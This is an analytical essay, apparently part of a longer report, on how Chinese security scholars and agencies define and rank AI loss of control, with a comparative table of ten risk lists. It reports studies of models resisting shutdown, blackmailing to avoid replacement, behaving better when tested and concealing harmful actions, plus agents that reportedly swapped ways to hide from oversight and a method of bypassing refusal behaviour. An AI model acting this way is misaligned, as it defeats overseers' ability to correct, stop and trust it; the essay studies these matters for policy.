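Treating the worst case as certain is a poor way to set a budget. Suppose an AI catastrophe has a one in 1,000 chance of happening each year and would cost 1 trillion yuan, while a flood has a one in ten chance and would cost 20 billion. The expected losses are 1 billion yuan a year from the AI and 2 billion from the flood, so officials should spend at least as much on the flood. If they treat the catastrophe as certain, its expected loss becomes the full trillion, 500 times that of the flood. They would have to treat an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war the same way, and the rule would give them no way to choose which of the three to fund.

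Weng's rule has some merit, because nobody knows the probability that AI will escape, and an official who would rather do nothing can always guess a low one. Nuclear engineers similarly assume that a reactor's largest cooling pipe has broken to test whether the emergency cooling copes, but they still use estimates of probability and cost to decide which further improvements are worth paying for. Weng's rule works the same way in an exercise where a ministry asks what it would do the morning after an escape.

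He does not follow the rule consistently either. His capability grades and his proposal to give riskier systems more backup distinguish between degrees of danger. Officials could use these to allocate money, although the deposit for robots depends only on the maximum possible damage. It would be higher for a huge robot arm in a locked factory than for a small drone above a crowd.

An official who really believed escape was certain would also spend more on recovery than on prevention, since they would expect prevention to fail. But nearly all of Weng's worst-case controls are meant to work before or during an escape. The offline water and power system would be more useful afterwards, but he lists it under ordinary precautions.

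### Could anyone build the controls?

Physical cut-offs are the easiest, because electrical engineers already build devices that trip independently of the software they protect. They work best for a robot or a single data centre. A cut-off cannot stop a copy running elsewhere, and it can cause harm if a hospital depends on the system. Weng's offline backup deals with the harm to the hospital but not with the copy.

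Weng also expects the threat of destruction to deter AI from crossing the line, but this argument is weaker. A system that understood the threat might behave only until it could disable the switch, a possibility that Liu Yuqing and colleagues had discussed as the "treacherous turn". There is some evidence that current models conceal what they do. Concordia AI describes a 2025 study with authors from Tsinghua University that ran 14,400 simulated decisions with 12 leading models. Many models chose harmful actions and then tried to cover them up, and models that reasoned better were often more deceptive.

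Governments could introduce capability grading quickly, but Weng's main test hardly distinguishes between models. Ordinary chatbots already write code, so almost every large model would count as high-risk and need a monthly audit. A better test would be how long a model can work without supervision, or whether it can break into other computers.

Monitoring a model's reasoning is partly possible. Researchers at Xi'an Jiaotong University found that, in models that handle text and images, certain components respond to unsafe requests, and they used these to build a detector. According to Concordia AI's summary, it cut the success rate of attacks from 80% to less than 5%. But the detector looks for bad requests from users, while Weng needs to detect bad intentions in the model itself. His ethics check is harder still, because he wants one that nobody can bypass. Researchers from the City University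 of Hong Kong, Harbin Institute of Technology and Microsoft studied the internal patterns that lead a model to refuse requests and reported that an attacker could analyse them to get round its safety behaviour.

The safety threshold meant to tell officials when to act has a similar problem. Weng rejects a fixed threshold because AI and its surroundings keep changing. He wants developers to adjust the threshold continually, explain each change to outside reviewers and show users the current safety level. He still assumes that someone can locate it. In *生成式AI加速演进,新挑战怎么防* (roughly, "Generative AI is accelerating: how to guard against new challenges"), Ma (2026) reports that the engineer Wu Jiangxing said at a conference in January 2026 that generative AI's safety boundary is inherently uncertain, partly because ordinary computers and operating systems always contain undiscovered flaws. Regulators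 may therefore need wide safety margins instead of a precise line.

The international shutdown link is the least likely of the six. Governments would have to agree on which systems are similar, what counts as an extreme risk and who may order a shutdown. Qi Haotian of Peking University argues in *超越二元论* (roughly, "Beyond dualism", 2025) that states judge AI risk differently, which makes some more willing than others to cooperate or take precautions and causes friction between them. The link would also let foreign governments switch off Chinese AI, a form of control over supply that Chinese authors call a chokepoint. Washington would likewise object to China having that power over American AI. No government could shut down the models that Chinese and American companies have published for anyone to download. An agreement to warn one another and share test results would be a more realistic first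 step.

China could impose lifelong liability simply by passing a law, and it already applies a version of it to the heads of construction projects. But Weng acknowledges that AI errors often build up from small faults at many stages, so nobody can identify one responsible party, and that punishment cannot undo a catastrophe. He still expects developers who fear liability to design more carefully. Some will, but others will hide early signs of trouble, since a written warning could be used against them decades later. Protecting people who report faults promptly would reduce that temptation.

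### Giddens instead of the holistic concept

The article could have come from a department of sociology or engineering. Weng never names the holistic national security concept, though his grant funds research on national security law. He takes his theory from Giddens and from Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher who argued that technology must not endanger the conditions of life for later generations. The fear of escape comes from Nick Bostrom, who argued that AI could begin to improve itself faster than humans can control. Redundancy and circuit breakers are old engineering ideas.

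Weng's main link to Party language is "bottom-line thinking", which he turns into a design rule for machines. He mentions ideological infiltration once, when summarising another scholar's work on ChatGPT, and does not discuss whether AI might threaten the Party's hold on power. He submitted the article two weeks before the Politburo's April 2025 session on AI and revised it a month after, but does not cite the session.

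If Weng had applied the holistic concept, he would have had to ask how an AI's escape might damage political security and which organisations should respond, and the article would have been more useful to officials. He mentions "management departments" that collect deposits, but he doesn't say which ministry would operate a cut-off or who could order a city to switch to its offline system. Leaving the concept out, however, let him treat AI's escape as a danger to human society as a whole. A Party School author who starts with political security will probably discuss propaganda first, as Li Chunyan and the two Henan authors did.

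## Loss of control in Chinese security writing, 2023 to 2026

Weng Chunlu told planners to treat AI's escape from human control as certain, but he did not define what would count as an escape, and hardly anyone else writing in Chinese had done so. On 28 December 2025 CISS, the security centre at Tsinghua University, published a bilingual glossary entry on loss of control (失控) by Li Qiang, a specialist in military law. He found no established definition of the term for AI in Chinese literature, so he put one together from the word's everyday meaning, official guidance and international law.

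### Two ways to lose control

In ordinary Chinese, to control something is to steer or command it so that it stays within bounds. Drawing on a 2024 work on command and control, Li Qiang adds that whoever is in charge must be able to assess the thing accurately and correct it along the way. Under his definition, control of AI is lost if the system does not run by the rules or wishes that people set for it, or if people lose the ability to direct and manage it, and either failure is enough.

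A delivery drone that keeps dropping parcels at the wrong house isn't doing what its operator wants, but the operator can ground it at any moment. A trading program may do exactly what its owners want, but too fast for anyone to step in. An agent that pursues an aim nobody gave it and blocks attempts to stop it fails in both ways. Weng's worst case is the agent. Li Qiang's wording also covers the drone and even a chatbot that invents a court case, so an official who promises to prevent loss of control may be promising little more than reliable software.

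He also names two particular kinds of loss of control. In "behavioural" loss of control, a term from a 2025 white paper on AI agents, an agent leaves its planned course because its goal was badly matched to the task, its use of resources got out of control, or it drifted as it evolved, with unpredictable physical consequences. The second kind, from version 2.0 of TC260's governance framework, is loss of control over the knowledge needed to make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. In this case the model follows instructions, but the authorities lose control of dangerous knowledge because it answers terrorists' requests for help. Most English-speaking specialists would call this misuse.

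The remedies, which the glossary also takes from TC260, are similarly broad. They include guardrails that screen a model's inputs and outputs, early warning, emergency response, and international agreement on limits for the riskiest uses. A guardrail can catch a request for help with a chemical weapon, but it would do much less against an agent that copies files it should not touch while sending only harmless-looking messages. Of the listed measures, only regular testing by developers is aimed directly at finding out whether a model might escape.

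Li Qiang's most original suggestion is to apply the law on proxy forces to AI, putting "the AI system" in place of the armed group. International judges have used two tests to decide whether a state controls such a group. Under "overall control", the state must help organise, coordinate or plan the group's military actions, as well as funding, training or equipping it. Under "effective control", the stricter test, the state must have ordered the particular acts. The International Court of Justice applied effective control in 1986 to American support for the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, and the war crimes tribunal for Yugoslavia adopted overall control in 1999.

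If a company trains an agent, gives it tools and plans its task, and the agent breaks into a stranger's server to finish the job, the company has overall control because it organised the operation, but not effective control, because nobody ordered the break-in. The two tests give opposite answers, and neither would help an emergency official work out whether the company can stop the agent. Judges devised them to decide which state is responsible for a crime after it has happened, and a government can be responsible for a militia that no longer obeys it. The analogy would be more useful to a court dividing up liability than to an engineer.

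### How soon, and how urgent

Zheng Nanning lectured the Politburo on AI in April 2025. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai that summer, he warned that humans could lose control of AI through recursive self-improvement, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) on the conference. In recursive self-improvement, each version of an AI system builds a better successor.

The danger is largely one of timing. People can test a new version before they rely on it if it takes a year to build, but if it takes a day, several newer versions will have replaced it before the test results arrive. The 2021 paper on strong AI had made a similar point to other specialists, whereas Zheng had recently briefed the country's leaders. Chinese and foreign scientists who shared this concern signed a statement in Shanghai calling for red lines that AI must not cross.

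CAICT, the institute under the industry ministry, accepts the risk but treats it as less urgent. Its researchers published a 58-page report on 24 November 2025, which Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* (2025) summarises. The report lists "alignment resistance", meaning that a model resists efforts to make it behave as humans wish, and self-awareness as "frontier risks" in models. For self-awareness, it cites AI agents that conversed in a non-human language. This is weak evidence, because programs can switch to a more compact code for speed without being aware of anything.

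CAICT then ranks risks for regulators by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. Risks that are serious, likely and already present in current systems come first. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries are a medium priority, since they do relatively little damage but happen often. CAICT rates self-awareness and loss of control in artificial general intelligence "medium-low" because it considers them extremely severe but unlikely soon, and the technology immature. Risks from applications still at the experimental stage, among others, rank lower. CAICT adds that regulators should monitor loss of control over the long term and prepare for it technically.

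Giving loss of control lower priority is sensible in some ways, since inspectors are scarce, chatbots are leaking data now, and it is hard to design safeguards for a machine that nobody has built. But near-term likelihood is a good guide to priority only when the remedy is quick. A company can repair a leaking chatbot in a week or two. If it takes ten years to learn how to stop a system that resists, regulators should start ten years before they need the answer, however low the odds are this year. The technology's immaturity is a similarly flawed reason for lower priority, because designs are easier to change before thousands of companies depend on them.

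The ranking also depends on tying loss of control to general intelligence. In a separate report from January 2026, CAICT's researchers describe troubling behaviour in models already on sale. They treat it as an endogenous problem, caused by emergent abilities that nobody can predict from theory or confine through training. They cite an experiment by Palisade Research, an American group, in which OpenAI's o3 model refused to shut down in 7 of 100 runs, despite an explicit instruction to allow it. In another test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail 84% of the time when faced with being switched off.

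Both results come from artificial situations. Anthropic deliberately left its model a choice between blackmail and accepting its replacement, so the 84% is weak evidence about ordinary use. A third finding is more awkward for CAICT, which does much of its work through tests. Some large reasoning models, and agents with memory, behaved more safely when they recognised that they were being evaluated. CAICT therefore recommends confusing a model about whether it is in training, under test or in real use, hiding tests inside routine tasks, and monitoring its reasoning as well as its answers. All of these methods come from foreign researchers. CAICT also admits that everyone's understanding of AI safety is limited, because it is based on current technology and the risks already known.

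It is unclear where a model that evades shutdown in 7% of tests belongs in CAICT's ranking. The model already exists, which would suggest the top category if the harm were serious. But evading shutdown is also a small instance of loss of control, which CAICT ranks below chatbot leaks.

Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, proposes a law that would let the State Council, China's cabinet, temporarily suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk AI technologies, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. Concordia AI reports that he cites scientists' warnings about superintelligent systems and rejects the idea that China can develop AI first and regulate it later. The power would have little downside even if the danger is remote. It would work well on a Chinese company with a dangerous model still in its own data centre, provided officials recognised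 the danger in time. Zhou concedes that Chinese lawyers disagree on whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law at present.

Zeng Yi, a Chinese Academy of Sciences researcher who wants superintelligence to be developed slowly, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University led a group of about 40 experts who reported to the World Internet Conference in November 2025. The group warned of loss of control as AI approaches superintelligence, and proposed cross-border early warning and emergency procedures that could suspend risky experiments or stop a model's deployment. China's internet regulator organises the conference, so its officials could easily have read the report, but the official accounts of the opening and plenary sessions hardly mention AI.

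### Su and Jia against the nuclear comparison

People who fear an AI catastrophe often look to nuclear arms control for ways to prevent one. Su Ruolin and Jia Kai trace the idea through Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who wants to restrict the spread of the most capable models, and Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, who wrote about AI arms control in 2023. In July of that year, UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Su and Jia think the comparison with nuclear weapons misrepresents the technology and leads to bad policy.

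Su and Jia start with how nuclear technology and AI spread. Denis Hayes, who organised the first Earth Day in 1970, argued that nuclear power needs a central authority because its free spread would do irreparable harm, while solar power suits looser organisation. Su and Jia think AI is more like solar power, because it develops through open-source software and shared research, and its value depends on people finding unplanned uses for it.

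Su and Jia also distinguish two kinds of ignorance. A nuclear inspector knows what the danger is but may not know where a country has hidden it. With AI, they say, the regulator and everyone else involved share a "common ignorance" because none of them can foresee what the risks will be or where they will appear. An agency built to count warheads and guard uranium would therefore not know what to look for.

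People still find the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons convincing because both technologies seem "disruptive". Su and Jia reply that this shows only that each stands out from other technologies of its own time, not that the two are alike. They add that scholars who write about AI and international security have often spent years on nuclear questions and draw on what they know.

Most of the policy harms Su and Jia describe are to development. Governments that treat AI like a bomb push research into secrecy and away from open source. They also pour money into AI and may miss the next important technology. Countries that came late to nuclear weapons remember how the Non-Proliferation Treaty shut them out, so the prospect of a similar treaty for AI could encourage them to rush ahead before it takes effect. Su and Jia prefer to compare AI with the internet, biotechnology or electricity,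 and its regulation with that of food safety. They advise experts to discuss short-term and long-term risks separately and not to let talk of "superintelligence" and doomsday distract from present problems.

This is a good argument against copying the nuclear system, but a weaker one for worrying less about loss of control. If nobody can foresee what AI will do, nobody can be confident that it is unlikely to escape human control. Biotechnology, which they prefer as a comparison, is arguably closer to that fear than nuclear weapons are, since a virus can leak from a laboratory and copy itself. They are also too quick to dismiss controls on materials. Although a finished model is easy to copy, the chips for training one are not, and even DeepSeek, their counterexample, needed a good deal of computing power.

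One argument that Su and Jia published in 2025 is now out of date. They wrote that governments built much of the Cold War's nuclear safety system after scares such as the Cuban missile crisis, whereas AI had not yet had a major crisis.

### Qi Haotian on which risks rivals will manage together

Qi Haotian's article appeared in the same issue of the Peking University journal. Qi asks why governments that compete over AI still cooperate on parts of it, and points to the level of risk (how much harm an application could do) and how easy the risk is to recognise. Engineers can often find a coding error or a data leak early by testing. Risks from several systems interacting, or from long use in a changing environment, are much harder to spot, and may build up slowly and then appear all at once.

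| | Easy to recognise | Hard to recognise |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | Joint prevention, as with AI and nuclear weapons | Race and confrontation, as with AI cyberattacks and autonomous weapons |
| Lower risk | Joint development, as with smart factories | Cautious separation, as with AI's demand for electricity |

Governments can agree about a danger they both see clearly, but when the danger is unclear, each suspects the other's intentions and tries to get ahead. Loss of control appears in both high-risk categories. Qi says that putting AI into nuclear forces could lead to an extremely serious crisis or a loss of control, which gives China and the United States a reason to cooperate even without trust. Xi and Biden agreed in Lima in November 2024 that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Qi expects a race, however, in autonomous weapons and AI cyberattacks,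 which could also slip out of control and start or widen a conflict.

Qi thinks relations can change as people learn to recognise a risk. Countries in a race could move towards joint prevention if better tests showed them the same danger. This gives governments a practical reason to fund research on detecting loss of control, and it is the most useful idea in the article. The worst case is a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test. Such a model is dangerous and hard to detect, so by Qi's reasoning it would drive governments apart when they most needed to share what they knew.

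The scheme is less exact than the table suggests. Qi calls recognisability close to an objective property, but it also depends on what governments and companies choose to reveal. If a laboratory sees a danger and tells no one, that danger will look hard to recognise to everyone else. The cells also describe cases Qi already knew, and he does not use them to predict a new one. He is nevertheless more open than Su and Jia to learning from the Cold War, and mentions discussions about borrowing the idea of the hotline between Washington and Moscow and about notifying other countries of AI emergencies.

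### Terrorists first

In March 2026, after talks in Munich the previous month with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Swiss mediation group, CISS published *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (roughly, "How non-state actors misuse AI, and what this means for international security"). The 32-page paper, by six authors, covers terrorists, criminals and hackers. By comparison, CISS's glossary entry on loss of control is seven pages long, and about half of that is the English translation.

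None of the six essays is about AI that escapes its operators' control. Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, calls "meaningful human control" a red line that everyone must hold, and then returns to misuse. That focus is natural in a report on misuse, but the centre chose the topic, and the essays make its appeal clear.

Misuse is easier to argue about than loss of control, partly because scholars can point to real examples rather than a machine that does not yet exist. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at the centre, describes a video that supporters of Islamic State's Khorasan branch circulated after the attack on a Moscow concert hall in March 2024, in which an AI-generated newsreader announced the group's claim of responsibility. Xiao discusses a RAND study in which three chatbots from 2024 gave fairly accurate technical guidance relevant to making a virus. However, Sun calls terrorists'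 use of language models scattered and experimental, and Xiao says the evidence of real misuse is still at an early stage.

Zheng Lefeng, a doctoral researcher at the centre, gives three reasons why China and the United States could cooperate on loss of control. They face the same threat, the subject is technical and relatively free of ideology, and neither country would be asking the other to limit its AI development, only the most dangerous and least controllable uses. Zheng describes the aim as "non-proliferation" for AI, but concedes that the nuclear system cannot simply be copied because AI is cheap, commercial and easy to obtain. Su and Jia would probably object to the term "non-proliferation" but agree about the nuclear system.

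Some of the material would also fit an essay on loss of control. Sun discusses Jaswant Singh Chail, who set out to kill Queen Elizabeth II in 2021 after weeks of conversation with a chatbot he treated as a girlfriend. Sun presents this as a warning of how extremists might use such programs. But no extremist group ran the chatbot, and its makers presumably did not intend it to encourage an assassin, so it was out of control by the first half of Li Qiang's definition.

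Li Qiang does something similar in his essay on misuse, which appeared three months after the glossary entry. He lists "reward cheating" among the ways outsiders might abuse AI agents, beside tampering with an agent's memory and misusing its tools. Specialists normally use the term for a system that finds a shortcut to a high score, like the cleaning robot that covers its camera, and this can happen without any outsider. Lu Chuanying of Tongji University likewise treats a property of the system as something people might exploit, listing AI's growing capacity to evolve by itself among the conditions that help abusers.

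Technical bodies also put more work into misuse and near-term faults than into loss of control. Alongside its November 2025 ranking, CAICT tested 15 open-source coding models and found that people without expertise could get working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, according to Concordia AI. CAICT rated two of the models high-risk and nine medium-risk. TC260's 90-page study of agents focuses on data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread between systems. In *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, Concordia AI sees some worry about human control in the study's proposals to limit agents' autonomy and build in ways to intervene.

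Concordia AI found a similar pattern in its own tests of leading models, announcing in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. Developers have more practice with misuse, where they can collect harmful requests and train a model to refuse them, but they have no comparable set of examples in which models escaped control.

### After the agents broke out

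The academic articles and CAICT reports described above all appeared before OpenAI's agents reportedly took over a German wiki in May and June 2026, so they cannot show whether the incident changed anyone's mind.

Officials have clearly changed what they say. The Ministry of State Security's September article on the wiki was one sign, and Concordia AI led its 10 September briefing with the internet regulator's concern about loss of control. That concern was growing before the incidents. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) noted it in version 2.0 of TC260's framework, which came out eight months before the agents reached the wiki. Li Yan of CICIR also warned in 2025 of humans losing control. The incidents gave officials an example of what their expert advisers already feared.

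That example weakens CAICT's "medium-low" ranking most. The agents were far from the self-aware general intelligence CAICT had in mind, yet they cooperated to get round their restrictions outside the test. Either regulators need a separate, higher-priority category for ordinary agents that evade control, or "unlikely soon" was wrong. Su and Jia can fairly say that a hijacked wiki is not comparable to the Cuban missile crisis. Their idea of common ignorance looks stronger than before, since a regulator would have been unlikely to predict that agents would use a message board to swap ways to hide.

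Li Qiang's definition works rather well. The agents were not doing what people intended, which alone meets the definition. They had also escaped effective oversight by exchanging advice on hiding their activity. But OpenAI could presumably still have switched them off once it knew. Control failed because nobody was watching the right place, and a better emergency switch would not have fixed that.

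Dialogue on AI between China and the United States has moved faster than most of these scholars could have expected. Zheng Lefeng wrote in March 2026 that official talks had stalled after one meeting in Geneva in May 2024, and urged both governments to restart them while relations were better. By 22 May, Concordia AI was reporting that the two countries had launched an AI dialogue and that Chinese experts were cautiously optimistic. The Chinese ministry's article about the wiki came four months later, so that incident is unlikely to have prompted the dialogue.

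After Xi and Donald Trump met in September, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel resembles the emergency notification that Qi had described as a subject of discussion a year earlier. Under Qi's theory, the incidents should help such a channel because both governments can now recognise a danger that used to be hypothetical.

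Incidents in which an agent escapes from a company's tests also make the conversation between the two governments more uncomfortable. Zheng thought misuse was a promising subject because it did not require either side to limit its own AI development. After an escape, the other government will first ask about the company, what it was testing and whether it should have run the test at all.

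## Ten risk lists compared: how often uncontrollable AI appears

Some Chinese specialists worried about AI evading human control years before OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki, but it is easy to overestimate how many security authors shared the worry. As a check, this section compares ten lists of AI risks from different institutions, dating from 2018 to 2026, and counts how many include uncontrollable AI.

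### The texts and the coding rule

The oldest text is CAICT's 2018 white paper, and the newest is the Ministry of State Security's 2026 manual on the agent OpenClaw. The table also includes the ministry's 2023 article on AI. Li Yan's 2025 interview represents CICIR, and Weng Chunlu's 2025 article represents the Central Party School. The official framework is version 1.0 of the one TC260 published in 2024. The Education Ministry's 2020 guidance outline stands in for a textbook because it sets out what national security courses should teach.

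The other three are academic articles. Fang Binxing and colleagues wrote about AI-driven cyberattacks in 2021. Huang Rihan and Yao Haolong wrote about ChatGPT in 2023. Mo Hongwei (2024), of Harbin Engineering University, wrote *大语言模型对国家安全的挑战与应对* (roughly, "Large language models and national security: challenges and responses") for a journal on the security of intelligent systems. Mo focuses on the harm these models can do to data security, cultural security and social stability.

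A text gets a mark in a column if its authors name that danger as something AI causes or worsens. Recommendations do not count, nor do dangers they only report from someone else's work. "Data" covers theft, leaks and training data that is biased or tampered with. "Ideology and politics" covers propaganda, false information and threats to the political system. "Military use" means AI in weapons, command or supply.

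To count as naming loss of control, a list must describe an AI system acting beyond human command, whether or not this has happened yet. The word "controllable" alone doesn't count, because it is often a slogan. It occurs at least six times in the parts of CAICT's paper that DigiChina translated, in phrases such as "controllable ecology", and never refers to a machine that people cannot stop. Mo recommends an "independent and controllable" system of innovation, which is about who owns the technology. Alarming language alone doesn't count either. In *A Reshaped World?*, Huang and Yao cite the opinion that "ChatGPT may be the end of civilization", but the fear is that people who rely on it will stop thinking critically.

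This rule is narrower than Li Qiang's definition in the CISS glossary, under which a system is also out of control if it merely fails to work as people intended. Li's definition would include any serious malfunction, and most of the ten texts mention one.

The marks for Fang's and Mo's articles are based on their abstracts, and those for the ministry's texts and Li Yan's interview are based on press and newsletter accounts. A blank in those rows is weaker evidence than a mark, because summaries leave things out. For example, the abstract of Qi Haotian's 2025 article names military use, critical infrastructure and sensitive data as the typical high risks, but the article itself also discusses loss of control.

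### A borderline passage

The hardest decision concerned Fang and colleagues. Their abstract predicts "distributed autonomous cooperative attacks" and "self-evolving attacks".

This passage counts only as a cyberattack, because it presents these programs as weapons that somebody chooses to launch and does not describe one that turns against its maker or ignores an order. There is a good case for counting it as loss of control too, since a malicious program that rewrites itself after its release may do things its maker never planned, and the maker may be unable to call it back. Counting it that way would add one to the last column of the table.

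| Text | Data | Cyberattack | Ideology and politics | Economy and jobs | Military use | Foreign dependence | Crime and terrorism | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAICT, 2018 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | – | – | – |
| Education Ministry outline, 2020 | – | – | – | – | yes | – | – | – |
| Fang and colleagues, 2021 | – | yes | yes | yes | yes | – | – | – |
| Huang and Yao, 2023 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | – |
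| Ministry of State Security, 2023 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | – | – | – |
| TC260 framework 1.0, 2024 | yes | yes | yes | yes | – | yes | yes | yes |
| Mo, 2024 | yes | – | yes | – | – | – | – | – |
| Weng, Party School, 2025 | yes | – | – | yes | – | – | – | yes |
| Li Yan, CICIR, 2025 | – | – | yes | – | – | – | – | yes |
| Ministry of State Security, 2026 | yes | yes | yes | – | – | – | – | – |
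| Total | 7 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

### Counts, order and space

Ideological and political risks appear most often, in eight of the ten texts, followed by data risks in seven. Loss of control appears in three. Foreign dependence appears in two, as does the category of crime and terrorism.

The count for foreign dependence is surprisingly low, given how much Chinese authors write about chips. They tend to discuss dependence in their recommendations, which the coding rule excludes. CAICT's researchers mention the "stranglehold" on basic technology in their recommendations but not in their classes of risk, and Mo and Li Yan both treat self-reliance as an answer to other problems. If recommendations counted, the total would rise from two to five.

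AI crime has its own specialist literature. Gao Jianxin, Sun Jinping, Cai Yukun and colleagues (2025), of the Beijing police, list biased algorithms, data leaks, false content and misuse as sources of new crimes in *人工智能犯罪与我国对策研究* (roughly, "AI crime and how China should respond"). A researcher who looks only at the headings of a risk list can miss a serious danger. According to *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), a CAICT report puts hazardous chemicals under "content security", in the same subcategory as gambling and pornography.

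The order of the risks does not follow the doctrine closely. A heading in the 2025 white paper on national security calls for putting political security first, but only one of the ten texts, by Fang and colleagues, begins with it. Huang and Yao come close by starting with public opinion. The Ministry of State Security began its 2023 list with data theft and ended with military harm, according to Global Times. Mo also starts with data. CAICT starts with networks and data and ends with the political system.

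CAICT, TC260 and the ministry seem to order risks from those closest to the computer outwards to society and the state. This order is natural for people who think about technology, and readers can infer little from it about which danger the three bodies consider worst.

Loss of control comes last of the 26 risks in TC260's framework and has no countermeasure of its own. It comes first in AI Safety in China's account of Li Yan's interview, though much of the interview is about American policy. Weng gives it by far the most space, with six controls for the worst case. His is also the only one of the three texts entirely about extreme AI risk, so the comparison slightly favors him.

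### By institution and by year

In this small group, whether a text lists loss of control as a risk depends more on its year than on its institution. None of the five texts from 2018 to 2023 does, while three of the five from 2024 onwards do.

One likely reason is that Chinese leaders began to talk about uncontrollable AI abroad. In November 2023 China signed the Bletchley Declaration at Britain's AI Safety Summit, where the Chinese vice minister of science and technology stressed that AI must remain under human control. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a report by Concordia AI, says that Premier Li Qiang (not the legal scholar of the same name) discussed "red lines" for AI at Davos in January 2024, and that the foreign minister, Wang Yi, listed human control among China's aims that spring. An author who raised the subject after that was following the leadership. Better models probably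 mattered as well, and ten texts are not enough to separate the two causes.

The pattern by year applies only to security writing. Authors in law, computing and the history of science described uncontrollable AI between 2018 and 2021, and none of them is in the table.

Lists from the same institution differ as much as lists from different institutions. The abstract of Li Yan's 2024 article names no specific danger, and Wang Yukai's 2026 list from the Central Party School leaves out loss of control. If those two replaced Li's interview and Weng's article, only TC260's framework would have a mark in the last column.

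Two other substitutions would raise the count to five. A paper on strong AI by Liu Yuqing and colleagues could replace Fang's article from the same journal issue, and the Ministry of State Security's piece on the German wiki could replace the OpenClaw manual it published six months earlier. The count could therefore be anywhere from one to five, depending on which text represents each author or institution. These ten chosen texts show a pattern, but they can't establish how common it is in the wider literature.

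The 2026 manual is also a debatable case, because it deals with an agent that can act by itself. AI Safety in China reports that the ministry warned of OpenClaw spreading misinformation, and that the national cybersecurity emergency team separately warned that the agent could misread what its user wants. Neither warning describes an agent that its user cannot stop, so the manual gets no mark for loss of control.

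### What larger counts can add

Bibliometric studies cover far more texts, using software to map hundreds of publications by keyword, author and date, but they address slightly different questions.

*中国国家安全研究进展与展望* (2023; roughly, "Progress and prospects in Chinese national security research") covers publications from 2001 to 2021. Output rose unevenly, researchers seldom worked in close networks, and new topics were scattered. The study's recommendations cover the discipline itself, the security system and intelligence work, but not AI. That fits the table's early rows, but the data end a year before ChatGPT's release.

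*基于CiteSpace的人工智能伦理风险研究进展* (roughly, "Progress in research on AI ethics risk, based on CiteSpace") compares Chinese and international publications from 2014 to 2024. The number of publications in both groups grew slowly at first and then very fast. Chinese researchers wrote more about ethics in education and about governance, while those abroad wrote more about medicine and mental health. In China, the focus moved from the technology towards ethical norms, the coexistence of humans and machines, and shared values. Loss of control is not a main topic in either group, though researchers who worry about it may publish under "safety" instead of "ethics".

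A third study, *人工智能与公共治理* (roughly, "AI and public governance"), finds that ten years of articles in leading Chinese and foreign journals treat AI either as a new tool of government or as something to govern. Security scholars who call AI an enabler differ in the same way from those who call it a domain, so the split is not unique to security scholars or to China.

*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) uses a network of words that occur together to examine how official American, European and Chinese texts turn AI into a security matter. In the Chinese texts, "artificial intelligence" occurs 371 times, *anquan* 196, "data" 89 and "content" 73. *Anquan* occurs less often than "artificial intelligence" but has direct links to more of the other words, about 29% of them.

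"Loss of control" is not among the 20 leading terms in the study's table. The list does include "service provider", "add" and "generation/synthesis", probably because of China's rules on labelling AI-generated material. The absence of "loss of control" is weak evidence by itself, because a warning that appears once in an official document would never reach the top 20. The list does show that these documents are largely about companies and content.

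Chinese developers' tests have a similar emphasis. CAICT's November 2025 report, as summarised by Concordia AI, says foreign safety tests focus on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests focus on whether a model complies with China's laws, policies and values. If developers mostly test for the risks on the usual lists, they will collect little evidence about others.

The picture is different in computer science. For *The State of AI Safety in China*, published in May 2024, Concordia AI collected roughly 130 papers with substantial Chinese authorship on the safety of the most advanced models. They appeared at an average of nearly 15 a month in the six months before publication, up from six a month in the preceding seven months. The largest share was on alignment, meaning work to make a system's behaviour match human wishes. Researchers at Tianjin University had built a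 test for "power-seeking" and "self-awareness" in language models. Concordia AI left out most work on protecting AI from attack, which Chinese authors also call *anquan*, so its figures cannot be compared with the totals in the table. They do suggest that the researchers best able to explain how control might fail were working in computing departments while the security schools were still writing about data and ideology.

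Concordia AI also looked at China's industry associations and found that their projects on AI *anquan* mainly concerned content and data.

*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024), by contrast, collects Chinese statements that acknowledge extreme risks, found by searching for terms such as "general artificial intelligence", "existential risk" and "alignment". It gives priority to officials and academics from institutions that advise the government. The collection shows that influential people in China have voiced these fears, but not how common the fears are. According to its methodology section, the search was not meant to be systematic.

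A proper count would start with every article on AI in the main national security journals over the same years. Searching them for *shikong* ("loss of control") would be misleading, since Chinese authors also use the word for scientific data that falls into the wrong hands and for online opinion that officials can no longer steer. Someone would have to read each passage to decide what was out of control and who had lost control of it.

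## How outsiders read this literature

A foreigner would need good Chinese, access to the journals and a lot of time to find every Chinese passage about AI getting out of control and check what each author meant. Most people rely instead on a few translators and newsletter writers, who determine which Chinese authors they hear about.

### Who picks the texts

Four American projects publish many of the full translations. CSIS's *Interpret: China* series prints the Chinese and English side by side and includes analysts' comments on some texts. CSET works mostly on official documents and explains awkward terms in notes. DigiChina also invites specialists to discuss important speeches. The Center for Strategic Translation adds a glossary that traces set phrases through older documents. In its edition of the Office of the Central National Security Commission's handbook, for example, the editors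 date the phrase "key core technologies" to the mid-2010s and find a similar phrase in planning documents from the early 2000s.

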